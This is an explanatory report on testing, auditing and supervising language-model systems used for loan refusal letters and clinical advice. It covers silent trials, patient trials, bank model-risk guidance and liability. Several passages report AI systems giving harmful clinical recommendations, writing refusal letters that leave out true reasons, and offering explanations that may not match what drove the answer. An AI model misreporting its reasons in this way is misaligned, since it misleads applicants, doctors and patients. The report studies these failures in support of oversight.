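In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system processes real cases as they arrive but nobody acts on its output. *AI as an intervention* recommends this to see how a model behaves under real conditions without affecting care. A silent trial of a chest-pain model would show how often the model's recommendation differed from the doctor's and what then happened to the patient. The hospital would also have a collection of real inputs, typed by hurried doctors and including their guesses, which testers could run again with one line deleted.

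*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a model's choices of antibiotic with clinicians' choices in 493 past hospital admissions. The model's choices agreed with a prescribing framework, fixed in advance, more often than the clinicians' did, and would have cost slightly less. The paper calls this an early step and not evidence of clinical superiority, because no patient received the model's choices. The study was also retrospective, so it couldn't reveal practical problems with live data, such as a result that arrives after the model has answered.

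*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that silent trials vary widely in method and terminology and that no formal guidance exists for them. A hospital that says it has run one may have done anything from logging the system's outputs for a week to comparing them with patient outcomes for a year.

Silent testing also can't show a lender whether applicants approved by the new model but declined by the current one would have repaid their loans, because they never get them. FinRegLab describes one way round this, in which a bank uses a new model on a limited basis to reconsider applications that its traditional model has declined. Some of those applicants then get loans, and the bank sees whether they repay. This does fairly little harm to applicants, since they had already been declined, but if the new model also declines them, the reasons it gives have to be accurate too.

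### Trials with patients

The fullest example of moving from a review of records to a trial comes from 16 Kenyan clinics run by the company Penda Health. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had asked GPT-4o for advice from within the patient's record. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 115 responses (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, and 67 of these recommendations appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed. In 118 other consultations, the advice helped reduce a risk in the clinician's original notes.

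This review came after clinicians had started using the tool. A silent trial could have found the same 7.8% without any harmful recommendations reaching the notes.

The trial followed in 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 103 clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the model's help, and 9,691 patients took part. By then the tool had changed and gave its advice automatically. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial couldn't establish a benefit. It found no sign of harm either, but the researchers estimate that detecting a modest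 difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, and the panel thought 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound, the clinicians' main mistake seems to have been ignoring good advice. Clinicians at other hospitals may be more likely to follow bad advice, which is a reason to run the trial with the people who will use the system.

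*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) took a more cautious approach to testing AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients before an appointment. A physician watched all 100 conversations live and could stop any of them under criteria fixed in advance, such as a risk of clinical harm, but never needed to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. AMIE also wrote management plans, which the researchers stored without showing them to patients or their doctors. Independent clinicians later rated these plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' own, but less practical and less cost-effective. Running this silent trial within the live one was sensible because it exposed people only to the part of the system that seemed ready.

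The study had no stops in 100 conversations, which puts the upper limit on the rate of stops at about 3%, by the same calculation as for the loan files. It also excluded patients who needed emergency care, so it provides no evidence about people like the woman with chest pain.

A trial validates only the use that it measures. The main results of Tao and colleagues' trial in China were that the average consultation fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes and that doctors and patients found it easier to coordinate and communicate. Those are good reasons to use the chatbot for taking histories, but they aren't evidence that its diagnostic reasoning is right. None of these trials tested whether the system's explanations were faithful, so even a large benefit to patients would have validated the system as a whole without showing whether doctors could believe its explanations.

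### Including wrong outputs

If a model is right 95% of the time, a doctor who reviews 20 test cases will see one error on average. One error is too few to find out whether the explanations help doctors reject bad advice. Testers can't give real patients advice they know is wrong, so this part of the trial needs recorded or invented cases. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues point out that language models can now produce realistic ones cheaply.

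A mammogram experiment that Sánchez reviews is a good model for this kind of test. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A hospital could run a similar test with chest-pain cases, showing half its doctors only the recommendation and the other half the recommendation and its explanation. The drop in accuracy wouldn't be exactly the same on the wards, where errors are rarer and doctors may be less alert to them, but the comparison between the two groups would still be useful.

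### What published trials leave out

A hospital that wants to rely on someone else's trial needs to know exactly what the researchers tested. The main reporting checklists are TRIPOD-LLM, for studies that develop or evaluate language models, and CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials of AI. Brodeur and colleagues reported their study according to TRIPOD-LLM.

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared 74 reports of randomised trials with the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline, and most fell well short. Only 23.0% fully reported which version of the system they had tested, and 36.5% fully reported its errors or explained why they hadn't analysed them. None fully described how they had handled poor-quality input. The scoring was strict, since a report that named the version could count as only partial if it didn't state whether the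 version had changed during the trial. Still, readers need to know which version a trial tested to judge whether the result applies to the version on sale.

CONSORT-AI also predates these systems. Ko and colleagues note that it doesn't cover the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) or the randomness setting, though both can change the model's answers. None of its AI-specific items covers whether anyone tested the system's explanations.

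### What the tests can't cover

Counterfactual tests cover only the facts that someone thought to change. A lender might test names, ZIP codes and ages on 3,000 applicants each and never test the time of day people applied. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose facts to change, which makes the list of tests longer but can't make it complete.

Altering a case can also make it medically impossible. Mayne and colleagues found that an earlier method, which changes one concept at a time, produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast-cancer records. For example, if a tester sets the number of affected lymph nodes to zero but leaves in a remark that the cancer has broken through a node's capsule, the record contradicts itself, and the model's answer may reflect that contradiction more than its usual reasoning. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by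 pairing real records, but when paired records differ in two features at once, the tester can't be sure which one changed the answer.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that suppliers release new model versions, organisations adjust their prompts and document collections change. Any of these can invalidate a test result. In the review of OpenEvidence, the same question asked from the same account a month later returned ten new references. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version, one that the supplier has agreed not to alter. If a supplier won't offer that, 3,000 clean tests in March are evidence only about the version in use at the time.

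### When a readable model or rule should decide

Cost is rarely the obstacle to testing. At the $0.04 per patient that the Kenyan trial reports for its language model, running 3,000 files in two versions each would cost about $240. The obstacle is the open-ended list of things that might influence a language model. A scorecard has a fixed list. If the time of day isn't on it, the time of day can't affect the score, and nobody needs 3,000 tests to establish that. (A scorecard can still contain a stand-in for race, such as a ZIP code, but at least everyone can see that it's there.)

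A lender should normally use an inspectable model to make loan decisions. Such models suit the tabular data in a loan file, and the lender can read the true reasons for a refusal off a scorecard. A program can then put those reasons into a standard letter. If the lender wants friendlier prose, it should give the language model the actual reasons and check the letter against them. Arunkumar V found that when three small models were given every reason for a refusal, an average of 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid, a higher rate than with any other prompt. He recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions from the decision function itself.

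A lender that still prefers a language model should be able to show that the model predicts repayment clearly better than the best readable model, that its decisions barely vary between identical files, and that it has passed enough tests to meet the limit set at the start. If the lender can't show all three, it should use the readable model for its decisions.

Hospitals have less choice, because no readable model can answer whatever question a doctor types. But some decisions have a written protocol with few inputs, and a hospital should make those decisions by protocol, particularly when a mistake can kill someone before anyone has time to check the reasoning. Whether to repeat a troponin test is one such decision. The hospital could program its record system so that no patient with chest pain goes home after only a single normal result from the first three hours. The language model could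 still summarise the woman's history and suggest other diagnoses, but neither its recommendation nor the doctor's guess about reflux would be enough to skip the second test.

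## Audit and supervision of systems in use

Tests before launch cover the system only as it was when tested. Once the lender is sending out letters, its internal auditors, bank examiners or a refused applicant's lawyer may want to check them. An audit is an independent check against criteria written in advance, while validation is the job of the people who build or use the system. An auditor may test the system directly or may only check that the lender validated it properly. Checking the paperwork is cheaper, but an auditor who does nothing else may never compare a letter with the decision behind it.

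Audit criteria have to be specific enough for a system to fail them. Almost any letter could pass "explanations must be transparent". A better criterion is "every refusal letter names the three factors that added most to the applicant's estimated risk". The letter to the man who wanted $12,000 fails it because it left out his recent credit applications. A hospital might require that deleting a doctor's guess from the notes doesn't change the model's recommendation.

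### What an auditor needs

To find out whether an explanation was true, an auditor needs:

- the complete input, including any documents the system retrieved and the developer's standing instructions
- the output
- the explanation exactly as the user saw it
- the version and settings of every model involved
- the ability to run altered copies of the case on that version

When a doctor asks a language model whether to discharge a patient, the hospital has to save the model's explanation at the time she reads it. If an auditor asks the model a month later why it recommended discharge, it will write a new explanation, which may differ from the one she relied on. Suppose she had typed "I think this is reflux" in her question and the model's answer didn't mention it. The saved records would show this, but the auditor would have to rerun the question without her guess to find out whether it affected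 the recommendation.

Developers of closed models sell access to them but keep their internal numbers secret. Auditors can still alter a case and rerun it, so this secrecy hinders them less than unannounced updates do. Suppose an auditor investigates a March decision in June, after the supplier has replaced the model. If deleting the guess from the case doesn't change the new model's answer, the guess may never have mattered, or the update may have fixed the problem. Rerunning the new model more times can't show which is true.

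A hospital or lender should get its supplier to promise advance notice of changes and continued access to old versions. A lender may need that access for years, because US borrowers have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. By comparison, ChatGPT is four years old. A lender that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy instead.

### What banks did from 2011

US banks already had routines for documenting, independently validating and monitoring the models they use, known as model risk management. For 15 years, the main text was the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covered quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, and divided a model into inputs, processing and a reporting component that turns the estimates into useful business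 information. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), told banks to validate all three components, including the reports.

The 2011 guidance wasn't written with language models in mind, but a summary that tells a loan officer why an applicant scored badly closely resembles a report. On that reading, a bank that validated its scoring model but not the text describing the scores hadn't completed its validation. A chatbot that read a file and answered "refuse" fitted the definition of a model less well, because its output wasn't a quantity. The agencies still wanted rigorous controls on such methods.

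The central idea of the Federal Reserve and OCC's guidance was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need an incentive to find fault, the competence to do it and enough influence to be heard. The agencies warned against leaving this to a model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a misleading refusal letter causes the loan department no trouble unless the applicant complains, so somebody outside the department has to look for the mistake.

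Banks were also supposed to review each model at least once a year. That is too slow for a language model that a supplier can change at any time. If an update the day after a review made 2% of refusal letters omit a principal reason, a lender that refuses 50,000 applications a year could send 1,000 faulty letters before the next review.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with a new version, numbered SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out actions as well as producing text, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For the man's loan, the new guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model that wrote his letter. It also wouldn't cover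 a language model that made the decision itself, although the true reasons for a decision are hardest to establish in that case.

The agencies also loosened their approach to the models that remain in scope. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, the old guidance was most relevant to institutions with at least $1 billion in assets, and the new threshold is $30 billion. The definition of a model now requires complexity and excludes deterministic rules. In 2011 the agencies generally expected validators to have no part in developing or using a model. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Internal auditors generally judge whether a bank's practices are rigorous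 without repeating the validation, so they may never test an explanation themselves.

Banks that ignore the guidance won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, though examiners can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

There is a reasonable case for leaving language models out of model risk guidance, since guidance built around stable models with numerical outputs could have produced a lot of paperwork and few useful tests. FINOS, an industry group for open-source software in finance, points out that fair-lending and adverse-action laws still apply, so a generative lending system is now "regulated by a different set of authorities". But those laws mostly concern what a lender must achieve, while model risk management dealt with who should check the work and how. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model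 risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers now have to answer those questions themselves.

They may have to do so soon. In its spring 2026 risk report, summarised in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC foresaw that banks might extend generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions", and listed lack of explainability and unsettled validation methods among the problems. The agencies promised in April to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds they had just excluded.

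### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI of every kind, so the framework applies to an ordinary chatbot as much as to anything more advanced. The OCC notes that it is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers the rest. It groups sixteen components under six pillars. The examples here apply the pillars to the lender's refusal letters and aren't the OCC's own:

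- Purpose defines what the system may do. The language model may put the attributions into words but may not choose the reasons.
- Risk concerns the consequences of a bad output, such as an applicant acting on a false reason.
- Control covers ways to prevent one. A program could compare every letter with the attributions before the lender sends it.
- Oversight establishes who monitors the system and who is accountable. A named manager could receive the number of mismatches each week.
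- Resilience means detecting and containing failures while the bank keeps working. The lender could switch to standard letters.
- Assurance is evidence that the controls still work. An auditor could slip in a faulty letter and see whether the program catches it.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank might consider when rating the risk of each use, along with reversibility, customer impact and autonomy. It adds that opaque systems can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law. An examiner who rates explainability still has to decide what counts as evidence of it, because a chatbot that gives fluent reasons for every decision looks highly explainable if nobody tests whether those reasons are true.

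The framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. Neither kind of review would necessarily have helped the man. An employee who read only his letter would have approved it because every statement in it was true, so the reviewer also needs to see the attributions.

The amount, frequency and independence of testing may all depend on how much is at stake. Banks may also adapt their validation to models that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. This could lead one bank to test a changing model more often and another to cite the changes as a reason to test less. The suggestion to monitor rare, harmful events as well as average performance is more useful, because a hidden influence may change only a few decisions.

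The OCC's framework for bank examiners doesn't bind banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC set no supervisory expectations and doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with the document. The framework gives examiners better questions to ask, but a bank can't fail an examination just because it lacks an answer to one of them.

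Examiners also have less room to press banks on these problems than they used to. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation concerns (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). The standards also limit supervisory lookbacks. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports both changes. A false reason in a refusal letter costs the bank very little, and a missing prompt log is a documentation problem, so such failures could easily fall below the new threshold for criticism unless the examiner treats them as violations of law.

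In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap limits on bank examiners because of AI-related risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Regulators themselves seem focused on security. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US agencies have asked banks about Chinese technology, AI agents in cyber defence and control of autonomous systems.

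### State and foreign supervisors

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The playbook could matter most for banks far below the $30 billion threshold, which include most state-supervised banks, because the new federal guidance is least relevant to them. A small bank is also more likely to buy its language model from a supplier than to employ someone who can test one.

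Supervisors elsewhere have been more willing to put generative AI under general guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover both generative AI and AI agents. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. It also suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model that performs better, provided the bank manages the added risk. They could still restrict such models when banks use them to calculate the capital they must hold, the paper suggests.

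A supervisor can reasonably let a bank use a model it can't fully explain, with limits, when the model estimates how much capital the bank needs. The supervisor can require a minimum amount of capital whatever the model's estimate, which protects depositors. Limits on the model's use don't give a refused borrower comparable protection.

### Hospitals check themselves

No agency examines a hospital's use of language models the way the OCC examines a bank's. The maker of a regulated medical device has to satisfy the FDA, but nobody has to validate exempt software before a doctor uses it. Oversight therefore falls to the hospital, which needs at least a list of the AI tools its staff use, a named person responsible for each, and a committee with the authority to refuse or withdraw a tool.

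In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most large US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends formal governance, disclosure to patients, data protection, staff training, checks for bias, continued monitoring and confidential reporting of safety incidents. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital couldn't lose its accreditation just for ignoring it.

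Monitoring after deployment should include the explanations. A hospital could keep 50 old chest-pain cases and run them through the model every month and after every update, once with a doctor's guess included and once without. If the guess starts to change more recommendations than it did at launch, the hospital may find out before a patient is harmed. Counting how often doctors accept the model's advice is easier but isn't enough by itself, because acceptance also rises when doctors stop checking.

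A hospital's duty to report an incident depends on whether the software is legally a medical device. If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. For a serious injury, it must notify the manufacturer. These duties don't cover software that isn't a device. Hospitals can also report incidents to patient safety organisations, which collect reports from many hospitals and look for patterns. Federal law keeps those reports confidential, which encourages staff to be frank but generally prevents an injured patient from using them in court.

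Inspectors have much stronger powers in banking than in medicine. Federal examiners can demand a bank's records and examine some of its service companies, though it is unclear whether that power extends to the developer of a general-purpose language model. Accreditors and state inspectors can visit a hospital and read its policies, but they have no routine programme for rerunning patients' cases. Neither sector has a binding standard for testing a language model's explanations.

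### The refused borrower's complaint

The man who wanted to borrow $12,000 has one clue that his refusal letter was incomplete. The separate notice about his credit score mentions recent credit applications, but the letter doesn't, so he writes to the lender.

| Step | Record | Person | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the complaint | Refusal letter and credit-score notice | Complaints handler | Send it to someone outside the loan department |
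| Check the letter | Attributions for his application | Compliance analyst | Open the scoring records |
| Find the cause | Prompt, model version and settings | Manager responsible for the letters | Rerun the language model |
| Correct the letter | New notice with the missing reason | Compliance officer | Overrule the original |
| Look for others | Every letter since the last update | Internal auditor | Get the model switched off |

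Lenders are more likely to have thrown away the prompt than any other record. Regulation B requires a lender to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the stated reasons for its decision until 25 months after it notifies the consumer. The regulation doesn't mention prompts or model versions. Without the prompt, the manager can't tell whether the language model dropped the credit applications or never received them. If the model never received them, the fault is in the lender's own program, and a better language model wouldn't fix it.

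If the lender is a national bank and dismisses his concerns, the man can complain to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose examiners can see the records he can't. The EU's AI Act will require lenders to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months once those duties apply. Six months is a short time for someone who discovers the problem only when another lender refuses him.

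### The returning patient

The woman with chest pain goes home and comes back that night with a heart attack. In her case the investigation begins with an incident report, because she doesn't know that a language model was involved.

| Step | Record | Person | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the incident | Notes from both visits | Doctor who readmits her | Report without a colleague's permission |
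| Recover the advice | Doctor's message, answer and explanation | Patient safety officer | Get the logs from the supplier |
| Test the guess | Model version and the results available at the time | Auditor with clinical help | Run the case with and without it |
| Protect other patients | Recent chest-pain discharges | Chief medical officer | Suspend the tool |
| Change the model | Results of the reruns | Supplier | Alter and release it |

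If the junior doctor used her own ChatGPT account, the hospital probably has no log, so the investigation stops at the second step. Such cases may be common, given how many hospital doctors Bagla found using AI without oversight.

If the reruns show that the doctor's guess decided the recommendation, the hospital can remove doctors' guesses before the model reads a case, or require the second troponin test whatever the model recommends. It can do either without waiting for the supplier. It should also look for other patients whom the model recommended sending home after a similar remark.

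### Who is liable

The law is clearest about refused loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes the lender responsible for its notices. The lender can't pass that duty to the company that supplied its language model, though a contract may let it recover some of the cost. An applicant can sue for actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000.

Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error in a notice if the lender can show that it was a mechanical, electronic or clerical mistake and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. The lender must still correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the error. It seems to be untested whether a language model's omission of a reason counts as an electronic error. A lender that compares every letter with the attributions would have a much better argument than one that trusted the model, so it has good reason to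 keep records of the comparison.

A doctor who uses a language model remains responsible for her own negligence. US courts generally ask what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and a chatbot's persuasive explanation is a weak excuse for skipping a test that she was trained to repeat. The hospital is usually liable too if it employs her. The law is much less clear on when it is reasonable to follow a model's advice, whether a doctor could be negligent for ignoring good advice, and how far the developer is responsible. US courts haven't agreed on whether software counts as a product under liability law.

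The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, so a developer that withholds its logs may lose the case. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone refused a loan.

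Insurance may not cover the remaining risk. The American Banker article cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps. The percentage is so large partly because generative AI was little used in 2021, but a hospital or lender should still check whether its policy covers wrong explanations before it has to make a claim.
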